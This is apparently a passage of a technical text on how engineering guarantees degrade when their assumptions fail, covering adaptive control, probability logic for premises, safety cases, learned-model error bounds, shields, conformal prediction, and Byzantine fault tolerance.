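A designer who does not know m can try an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own gains while it runs. By 1980, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable for any unknown system in a certain class. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the order of the system's equation and its exact relative degree, which determines how much the system delays very fast signals.

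No physical system meets these assumptions exactly, because every model leaves out some fast dynamics. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated one of the algorithms on a first-order system with two neglected modes that died out about 15 times as fast as the modelled one. The controller adjusted two gains, one for the reference signal (the desired output) and one for the measured output.

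| Reference signal | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

The last run shows the mechanism most clearly. The algorithm changes each gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the corresponding signal. With a reference of zero, the error is the measured output itself, so the feedback gain changes in proportion to the square of the output, which is never negative, and the feedback can only get stronger. This is harmless in the first-order model, where the loop is stable with any amount of feedback, but with the neglected modes included, the loop becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 17 in magnitude.

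The gain started at 0.65. A fixed controller with that setting would have tolerated a 26-fold increase, but adaptation used up this margin. In the runs at a frequency of 16.1, where the neglected modes put the feedback exactly out of step, the system became unstable through a faster mechanism. In the first run, this happened while the gains were still well within the range where a fixed controller would have been stable.

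Rohrs and colleagues found that the slow drift leads to instability however small the disturbance is, provided the disturbance lasts long enough. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long. Over unlimited time, any persistent disturbance therefore breaks the guarantee, but a small enough one will not cause instability within a single day.

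Karl Johan Åström replied in a commentary published with the paper. He argued that a constant reference signal can determine only one gain, so two gains can drift together along a curve without visibly affecting the output. He proposed a reference signal that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both. If the reference is unsuitable, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

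Rohrs and colleagues accepted that sufficient variation gives the system some tolerance, but warned that it may be extremely small. They recommended using these algorithms only with safety nets, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. In the same year, two of them wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* with their critic (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

Other work in robust adaptive control changed the adjustment rule. In one approach, the controller stops adapting when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. In another, it keeps the gains within fixed limits. A limit of 10 would have stopped the slow drift well before 17, though not necessarily the faster instability. Each change adds an assumption. The first requires a bound on the disturbance, and the second requires enough knowledge of the fast dynamics to choose a safe limit.

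### Errors outside the set, and the price of a margin

A margin covers only the kinds of error that the designer included in the set. The reactor's infinite upward gain margin assumes that cooling acts at once. With a 5-minute delay, the reactor becomes unstable when m exceeds about 6. Neither the delay nor a tenfold increase in m destabilizes the reactor on its own, but together they do. A designer who anticipated both errors could include them in the set.

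Enlarging the set usually worsens performance when the model is correct. The table compares four settings of the reactor's feedback u = −kx. The second column gives the long-run error with a correct model and a constant disturbance of 1 degree per hour.

| k | Error | Weakest cooling tolerated | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1°C | 50% of design strength | 36 minutes |
| 3 | 0.5°C | 33% | 26 minutes |
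| 10 | 0.11°C | 10% | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 0.03°C | 3% | 3 minutes |

Stronger feedback reduces the error and tolerates weaker cooling, but it leaves less room for delay. If engineers know that the delay never exceeds 2 minutes, they can use k = 30 and keep the temperature within 0.03 degrees. If they know only that it is below 20 minutes, they need a k of about 3 and must accept an error about fifteen times as large, even if the actual delay is zero.

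## Bounding a conclusion's failure by the probability that its premises fail

Engineers are rarely certain of a premise such as "the delay never exceeds 2 minutes", but they may be 99% sure of it and about as sure of each of the proof's other premises. If we measure each premise's failure by the probability that it is false, a single bound covers every valid argument on any subject.

### The sum of the uncertainties

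The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams based a probability logic on this theorem.

1. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, because the argument is valid.
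2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine (1975) refer to earlier proofs by Adams in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965) and by Patrick Suppes (1966).

In a conditional guarantee, the premises are the environment assumptions and the conclusion is the guarantee. The table shows the lowest probability the guarantee can have if each assumption has a 1% chance of being false.

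| Number of assumptions | Minimum probability, however the failures are related | Minimum probability if the failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |

These are minimum values because the guarantee may hold even when an assumption fails. With 100 assumptions, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem shows only that the probability that the guarantee holds is at least 0.

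The bound is tight, so no better one holds in general. Suppose there are 100 equally likely days, and each of 20 assumptions fails on a different one. Each assumption then has an uncertainty of 1%, but some assumption fails on 20 days. If the guarantee fails on all of those days, its probability is exactly 0.80. Adams and Levine state that this worst case is always possible if the premises are consistent and the conclusion does not follow when any one premise is missing. If all 20 assumptions failed on the same day, the guarantee would have a probability of at least 0.99. It therefore helps if the premises of such an argument tend to fail together.

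The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an equivalent form of Adams's idea of validity, in which the conclusion is as close to certain as one likes, provided the premises are close enough to certain. This is graceful degradation, with g(e) ≤ e when the violation e is the total uncertainty of the assumptions and the loss g(e) is the uncertainty of the guarantee. Every conditional guarantee therefore degrades gracefully in probability, even if, like the authenticity of AES-GCM when a nonce repeats, it is brittle by another measure.

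### The lottery and the preface

The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg made famous, is an example of the worst case. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement "ticket 1 will lose" has an uncertainty of only 0.001, as does the same statement about any other ticket. Together, the 1,000 statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. This is a paradox for anyone who thinks it rational to accept every highly probable statement and everything that accepted statements imply. The theorem allows this result because the uncertainties add up to 1, so the conclusion can have probability zero.

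In the preface paradox, an author believes each claim in a book but writes in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. If the book makes 500 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.7%. An engineer with a long list of assumptions can likewise be confident of each one and almost certain that at least one is false.

### Essential and redundant premises

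Adams and Levine found a better bound for arguments in which some premises can replace others. It uses minimal essential sets. Removing all the premises in such a set makes the argument invalid, but keeping any one of them leaves it valid. A premise's degree of essentialness is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or 0 if none does. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, each multiplied by that premise's degree of essentialness.

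For example, suppose a cooling system works if the power is on (p) and either the main pump (q) or the backup pump (r) works. The conclusion has the form "p and (q or r)".

| Premise | Uncertainty | Degree of essentialness | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: the power is on | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| q: the main pump works | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.005 |
| r: the backup pump works | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.005 |

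The plain sum is 0.021, and the refined bound is 0.011. Without the backup pump, the bound would still be 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, because in the worst case both pumps always fail together. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001, and the bound falls to 0.0011. Almost all the benefit of the backup therefore depends on the extra premise that the pumps fail for different reasons.

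A majority vote among several components can even be less reliable than a single component. Suppose a controller uses the majority result from three thermometers, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Without independence, Adams and Levine calculate a worst case of 15%, which occurs if exactly two thermometers are wrong whenever any is, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong 5% of the time.

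A designer should therefore try to reduce the number of essential premises and choose backups that do not share a cause of failure. In the cooling system with independent pumps, the power supply accounts for 0.001 of the total of 0.0011, so a third pump would barely reduce the total, while a second power supply could reduce it a lot.

Another option is to draw a weaker conclusion. Adams and Levine consider a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each say that they are Democrats, and each answer has a 2% chance of being false. The theorem gives no assurance that all 1,000 answers are true. But the conclusion that more than 900 are true has at most a 20% chance of being false, even if the errors are related. On average 20 answers are false, and if 100 or more were false over a fifth of the time, the average would be higher than 20. Similar reasoning can apply to distributed protocols that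 tolerate a limited number of failed machines.

### Harm after an assumption fails

The theorem allows for the possibility that the guarantee always fails when an assumption does. To see what a better design can achieve, we can split the probability of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the assumptions hold) × P(they hold) + P(harm if an assumption fails) × P(one fails)

If the guarantee rules out harm when its assumptions hold, the first product is zero. The proof does not bound the probability of harm after an assumption fails. A design that degrades gracefully reduces that probability.

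Suppose an assumption has a 1% probability of failing. If every failure causes harm, the probability of harm is also 1%. If the design limits harm to 2% of failures, that probability drops to 0.02%. To get the same result without changing the design, the engineer would have to make the assumption 50 times less likely to fail, which may be impossible if the assumption is about the weather.

### Flaws in the argument itself

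The proof may also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same split to whole arguments about catastrophic risks. If a report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that a catastrophe would then have a probability of one in a thousand. The total is

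10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about a thousand times the reported risk.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that flaws are at least this common. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These figures come from medicine and general science, so they are only a rough guide to how reliable a mathematical proof is.

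A computer-checked proof is much less likely to contain a calculation error, but the model it assumes may still be wrong. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

In another example, a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, put the probability of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a real flaw after the collider had run for five years. The analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

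Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' calculation is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which they acknowledge is very hard to estimate. But anyone defending a risk of one in a billion has to put some limit on that probability. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the limit must be below one in a million.

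Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. The study gives three arguments: such black holes would decay, any that did not would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and old stars would not have survived if stable, neutral black holes could quickly consume the Earth. Each later argument covers the case in which the earlier ones are wrong. Some errors could affect all three, so one cannot simply multiply their probabilities of being flawed.

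### Software that may be perfect

We can sometimes multiply probabilities without assuming that two components fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems like the one that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two channels can trigger the shutdown. Channel A contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody can plausibly claim that it has no faults. Channel B is much simpler.

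Even if different teams build the two channels, both may fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose 1% of emergencies are difficult, and each channel independently misses 10% of these and none of the others. Each channel then fails in 1 emergency out of 1,000. If the failures were independent across all emergencies, both would fail in 1 out of a million, but here both fail in 1 out of 10,000.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different property of channel B, the probability that it is imperfect. Perfect software, in their sense, never has a critical failure, however long it runs. If A fails in 1 emergency out of 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails in an emergency is at most

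0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

B can fail only if it is imperfect, and the bound assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which emergency occurs, so multiplying the probabilities is valid even if some emergencies are harder than others.

Formal verification can provide evidence that software is perfect, so Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes the probability of perfection as connecting proofs of correctness to claims about reliability. The proof must also cover the right properties, because software can meet its detailed requirements and still fail if those requirements are wrong.

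Dependence can return through the assessors' beliefs about the two probabilities. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers were careful or careless:

| Developers | Probability that A fails in an emergency | Probability that B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Careless | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

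The product of the averages is 0.00001, and the average product is almost twice that. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, assessors need only three estimates to calculate a safe bound that allows for this difference.

### Probabilities for one-off premises

A common objection is that nobody can justify a probability for a premise such as "this model of the reactor is accurate", because there is only one such reactor and so no frequency to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, mention the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather. But they also describe a failure caused by a verbal estimate: before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success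 meant.

Researchers have proposed ways to express confidence in an argument without probabilities. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Goodenough and colleagues count how many of the known doubts about an argument have been answered, such as 8 out of 10. This avoids false precision, but the count doesn't show whether the two remaining doubts are trivial or fatal. In *Certus* (2025), Diemert and Weber let assessors express confidence in vague terms and represent those terms with fuzzy sets, which something can belong to partially.

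*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Adams's theorem also needs only an upper limit on the probability that each premise fails, so "at most 1%" is enough. Past experience can sometimes supply such limits, as in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, which uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems. This replaces a guess about one system with a premise about how similar the systems are.

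### Premises that fail together

The objection that premises often share a cause of failure is a problem for the pump calculation, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. The sum of the premises' uncertainties is still a valid upper bound on the probability that the conclusion fails, however the failures are related.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine the claim that an AI developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within 7 days. To reach 95% confidence in this claim, which depends on seven components, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether one adds the doubts or multiplies the probabilities. Only the multiplication assumes that the components are independent, though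 the paper wrongly says that both methods do.

They also point out that the components may share a budget, a team and research findings. If this makes them tend to succeed or fail together, the true probability is higher than the product. A more thorough safety case also tends to get a lower score, because each added uncertain claim reduces it. A less thorough case may be open to the same doubts but leave them out of the calculation.

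Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both methods, but in their 2025 report they no longer recommend either for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on how the claims support the conclusion. For example, testing and automatic analysis of the code may each remove doubts that the other leaves, so together they can justify more confidence than either alone. Assessors then have to judge how much the doubts overlap, and that judgement is another uncertain premise. Without information about this overlap, the sum is still the best available bound when every claim is essential.

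### Premises that are false but nearly true

The probability that a premise fails does not measure how badly it fails. Suppose the proof for a heated room assumes that disturbances never change its temperature by more than 1°C per hour. Over a year, this is almost certainly false, but perhaps only by a little. The remedy is to combine the probability of a violation with its size. For the room with a = 0.5, which starts at its target temperature, the largest possible error is twice the largest disturbance. The probabilities in this table are invented.

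| Limit on the disturbance | Probability that a disturbance exceeds it during the year | Largest error if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C per hour | 99% | 2°C |
| 1.1°C per hour | 5% | 2.2°C |
| 1.5°C per hour | 0.1% | 3°C |

The original premise guarantees only a 1% chance that the error stays within 2°C. But the other rows guarantee a 95% chance that it stays within 2.2°C and a 99.9% chance that it stays within 3°C. In general, the probability that the loss exceeds g(e) is at most the probability that the violation exceeds e.

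Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make a similar change for software in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replacing a perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that channel B fails in at most 1 in 10 million emergencies. If channel A again fails in 1 in 1,000, the bound for the system is 0.0000001 + 0.00001 = 0.0000101, only 1% higher than if they were 99% sure that B is perfect.

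This remedy does not help a brittle system such as the lift, because the lift's sensor is almost never exactly right and even the smallest error can cause the full loss.

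## Guarantees proved on an inexact probabilistic or learned model

A guarantee can assume particular probabilities. For example, an engineer might use a model to calculate that a warehouse robot has at most a 1% chance of hitting a shelf during a shift. The calculation relies on the model's figures for how often the wheels slip, which are never exactly right. We therefore need to ask how wrong they are, as we did with the limit on disturbances in the heated room.

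The usual model for such calculations is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the available actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The guarantee has the form "in the model, the probability that this policy leads to harm within H steps is at most p".

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, the distance between a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.53 is 0.03. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

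A single random number between 0 and 1 can decide both coin tosses so that the coins nearly always agree. The fair coin shows heads if the number is below 0.5, and the bent coin if it is below 0.53. Each coin then has its correct probability of heads, and they disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.53, which happens 3% of the time. Such a joint draw is called a coupling, and any two distributions have one whose outcomes differ with a probability equal to their total variation distance.

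### How small errors add up

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within e of the real one. Suppose also that we run the model and the real system side by side, from the same state and with the same policy.

1. As long as the two runs have agreed so far, the policy chooses the same action in both.
2. With the coupling, the next states then differ with probability at most e.
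3. The probability that the runs separate at any of the H steps is at most H × e, by the same addition rule as for uncertain premises.
4. If they never separate, harm in the real system also means harm in the model, which has probability at most p.

The real probability of harm is therefore at most p + H × e. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to compare a learned model with the true one.

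The sum H × e can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, because it keeps adding the chance of a separation even in cases where the runs have already separated. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap, so the added risk is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. The table compares the two bounds for e = 0.0001.

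| Steps | Added risk, H × e | Added risk, 1 − (1 − e)^H |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 (no information) | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 10 (no information) | 0.99995 |

A version of their two-state example shows that no better bound holds in general. In the model, a machine in the safe state stays there forever, but the real machine moves to the harmful state with probability e at each step. The probability of harm within H steps is therefore 0 in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H in reality.

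The guarantee therefore degrades gracefully over a fixed number of steps, with g(e) ≤ H × e. It can be brittle over unlimited time, because the machine in the example eventually causes harm with probability 1, however small e is.

### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, often inside a model. The field's standard result on model error is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's expected total reward in the model and in reality. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is just below 1.

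Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right. As a share of the largest possible total, the original lemma bounds the error by

γe / (1 − γ)

and Lobel and Parr's exact version is

γe / (1 − γ + γe)

With e = 0.0001 and γ = 0.999, the original bound is about 10% and the exact one about 9%. Raising γ to 0.9999 gives weight to rewards some 10,000 steps ahead. The original bound is then about 100%, which makes it uninformative, while the exact one is 50%.

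The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and its total reward in reality. The policy that an agent finds to be best in the model usually isn't the best in reality. Lobel and Parr note that its real total reward falls short of the best possible by at most twice that bound.

### Where the bound is too pessimistic

The accumulation bound counts every separation of the two runs as permanent and harmful. But a drone that a gust pushes slightly further left than in the model is usually in no danger, and a controller that steers back towards the planned path brings the runs together again. The bound also adds up errors that can offset each other. If the model makes gusts from the left too rare on the way out and too common on the way back, the effects on the drone's final position may nearly cancel.

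The bound also assumes that the largest error occurs at every step. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that instead averages the error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model. If the robot never enters the loading bay in the model, errors there don't affect this version of the bound.

### Where its premise fails

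This average depends on the policy, so a new policy can make it much larger. Suppose the warehouse has a wet ramp where the model's error is 0.2, and the model is exact everywhere else. In the recorded data, the robot is on the ramp in 1 step out of 2,000, so the average error is 0.0001. The model underestimates the danger of slipping, which makes the ramp look like a good shortcut. If the optimized policy uses it in 1 step out of 20, the average error rises to 0.01. The simple bound then stops guaranteeing anything after 100 steps instead of 10,000.

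*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, describes a general problem: optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An error bound that holds for every state and action would limit how much worse the outcomes could be than predicted, but test data from one policy can't establish such a bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the simulation lemma can't be tightened much further, so improvements have to come from how the model is trained.

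Transitions missing from the model are another difficulty. If the model gives a broken wheel probability zero and the real probability is 0.00005 per step, the premise that e is at most 0.0001 can still hold. But it is hard to confirm that the real probability is so low. If no wheel broke in 20,000 samples, a standard 95% confidence interval still allows a probability of up to about 0.00018 per step. At that rate, the chance of a break within 10,000 steps is 84%.

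### Intervals instead of single numbers

A designer can build the model's error into the assumption from the start. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible distributions for each state and action. In an interval Markov decision process, lower and upper limits on each transition probability define this set. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the idea back at least to interval Markov chains in formal methods and bounded-parameter models in AI. The calculation is again a game, in which the policy picks an action and an adversary picks the most harmful distribution that the limits allow.

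For example, suppose a robot slipped in 0.1% of test steps and any slip counts as harm. If the true probability of a slip were exactly 0.1% per step, the risk of harm over 100 steps would be 9.5%. The table shows how the worst-case risk depends on the amount of test data, using 95% confidence intervals.

| Test steps | Slips | Interval for the slip probability | Worst-case risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
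| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00003 to 0.0056 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0005 to 0.0018 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 11% |

This is a threshold guarantee, with the threshold at the edges of the intervals. The coupling argument extends it slightly beyond them. If every true distribution is within e of one that the intervals allow, the probability of harm is at most p + H × e, where p is now the worst-case probability of harm over the intervals.

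An interval can miss the true transition probability if the data happen to be unrepresentative, and the chances of a miss add up across intervals. A model with 1,000 transitions needs 99.995% confidence in each interval to reach 95% confidence in all of them together. For the same amount of data, higher confidence requires wider intervals.

### Shields built on learned models

A shield is a program that prevents a learning agent from taking actions that would make harm too likely. Most shields need the true transition probabilities, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build theirs from probability intervals learned from samples.

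The shield keeps a budget, the probability of harm that the specification still permits. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 2% or to one where it is 10%. If the data put the probability of reaching the safer state between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst-case risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, and the shield allows the action. With less data, the interval might be 0.5 to 0.95. The worst-case risk is then 6%, so the shield blocks the action, even though the true risk may well be within the budget.

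The researchers tested shields in six simulated environments. One was a version of Pacman in which the agent had to avoid a ghost with probability at least 95% while collecting coins. The ghost moved towards the agent with probability 40% and otherwise at random. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and set the overall confidence in the intervals to 95%. For comparison, they built shields from the sample frequencies alone, without intervals.

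With small and medium samples, the shields without intervals often failed to reach the required level of safety, although their agents earned high rewards. The interval-based shields reached it in every environment, but their agents earned less when data were scarce. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is few for checking a 95% threshold, because an agent that is safe 90% of the time would get through all 15 without an accident about one time in five.

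Sampling alone can't rule out transitions that haven't been observed, so ruling them out takes an extra assumption. One option is to assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Another is to assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability, say 0.05. Then, if the observed transitions from a state are certain to have a total probability above 0.95, there can't be an unseen one. But rare failures often have probabilities far below any such minimum.

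When the state is a continuous quantity such as position, a shield needs a different kind of model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, which predict the next state together with a margin of error. As in the Simplex architecture, the agent may act only while a backup policy could probably still bring the system to safety. The proof assumes that the margins of error are reliable, that the dynamics have no sudden jumps, and that finer features of the distribution, such as its skewness, "are negligible and can be ignored". The theorem doesn't quantify "negligible", so a designer can't use it to work out how much less safe the system would be if the distribution were slightly skewed.

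### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without any model of the system's dynamics. Suppose a company has compared a program's predicted delivery times with 99 actual deliveries that were not used to train it. The company sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 12 minutes. For the next delivery, it reports the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

If the new delivery is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The interval's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true time, is therefore at least 90%. This holds however bad the prediction program is, though a bad one leads to wide intervals.

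The environment assumption is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 deliveries is equally likely. A snowstorm on the day of the new delivery violates it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that if the old deliveries are independent draws from one distribution and the new one comes from another, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two. If that distance is 0.05, a guarantee of 90% coverage becomes a guarantee of at least 85%. The degradation is graceful, with g(e) ≤ e, and it doesn't depend on the number of steps because the guarantee is about a single prediction.

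*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that also applies to data that drift gradually or depend on each other. Swapping the new data point with an old one changes the distribution of the whole list of errors, and the bound uses the size of that change as a distance. Coverage falls by at most the average of these distances over all the old points. For independent data, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two swapped points, so this general bound can be looser than the simple one.

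It also shows how to reduce the loss by giving less weight to old data. Suppose 50 old deliveries are at distance 0.2 from the new one and 50 recent deliveries are at distance 0.02. The bound on the loss is 22 percentage points with equal weights and 4 with only the recent deliveries, but the smaller sample often means wider intervals. On records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while their weighted version stayed close to it.

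Total variation can greatly exaggerate the loss of coverage. If one thermometer rounds to even hundredths of a degree and another to odd hundredths, their readings have no value in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1. But coverage depends only on whether an error is below some limit, and the rounding hardly affects that. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) therefore uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of falling below any one limit. In its example, the total variation bound can't guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, while the new bound can.

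### Checking temporal-logic specifications after a shift

Conformal prediction can also estimate whether a running system will meet a specification in signal temporal logic. A program predicts the rest of the trace and computes the trace's robustness value. Calibration on earlier traces shows how much these predicted values tend to exceed the true ones, and subtracting this error gives a lower limit on the true value. If the limit is positive, the system will probably meet the specification.

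The calibration traces often come from a simulator, so the real traces may have a different distribution. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by choosing a larger error limit. If the designer accepts a 20% chance that the limit is wrong and the total variation distance is at most 0.142, they calibrate the limit for a 5.8% chance (20% − 14.2%). The original 80% guarantee then holds for every shift up to that size.

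The experiment used a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay at or above 60 feet. Random variations in its height had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. Each of the 50 trials used 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights. When the method worked directly with the robustness value of the whole specification, only the corrected version reached the 80% target. A variant that sets separate limits for each part of the specification reached the target even without the correction, because its limits were already conservative.

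Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, repeated the test with a drone in a simulated swarm of five, which had to avoid 14 obstacles and reach a goal. The drones' reference speed was 6 in the calibration flights and 5.9 in the test flights. This change of less than 2% produced an estimated distance of 0.172. Across 50 trials, each with 500 calibration flights and 100 test flights, the coverage achieved with the correction was centred above the 80% target.

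The correction stops being useful once the shift reaches the accepted failure rate, here 20%, because the lower limit on the robustness value becomes minus infinity, which is trivially true. Just before that point, the amount of data needed rises sharply. By the published formula, a shift of 0.142 requires at least 17 calibration flights, and a shift of 0.199 requires 999.

The designer also needs a bound on the shift. In both studies, the researchers estimated it from flights under the test conditions, which is reasonable for checking the method. But someone with hundreds of flights from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly. The correction is most useful when the bound comes from another source, and for a system not yet deployed, it is hard to say what that source would be.

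### The certified radius of a neural network

Some guarantees about learned systems involve no probabilities. A network that recognizes road signs may change its answer when someone alters an image very slightly. For a given image, a verifier can sometimes prove that the answer stays the same for every image within a certain distance, called the certified radius. Suppose the network's score for "stop" is 3 points above its score for any other label, and this lead can shrink by at most 6 points per unit of distance. Then every image less than 0.5 units away also gets the label "stop".

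This is a threshold guarantee, like the tube around a trace with a positive robustness value. The label is certain at a distance of 0.49, but at 0.51 the proof gives no assurance, although the label may stay the same up to a distance of 10. With conformal prediction, by contrast, increasing the shift from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers coverage by at most one more percentage point. The network's scores also change gradually, since at a distance of 0.6 "stop" is at most 0.6 points behind another label. But this doesn't help a car that acts only on the label if another label scores even slightly higher than "stop".

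The verifier has to compute a separate certificate for each image. The certificate usually assumes exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't use. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every image within the radius.

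## Fault-count thresholds in distributed systems

A certified radius is a threshold on distance, but when several computers run a service together, the threshold is usually a count of faulty computers. For example, a bank might keep its account records on four computers, or nodes, so that the service survives the loss of one. The nodes use a consensus protocol to agree on the order of transactions. The protocol's proof assumes that at most f nodes are faulty. Under that assumption, it guarantees that working nodes never reach conflicting decisions (safety) and that they eventually reach a decision (liveness).

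How large f can be depends on what a faulty node might do. A crashed node stops, but a Byzantine node can do anything, including sending different messages to different nodes. The cause may be a hardware defect, a software error or an attacker.

### Why three nodes cannot tolerate one Byzantine fault

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that n processors can tolerate m Byzantine faults only if n is at least 3m + 1. According to a note published with the paper, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

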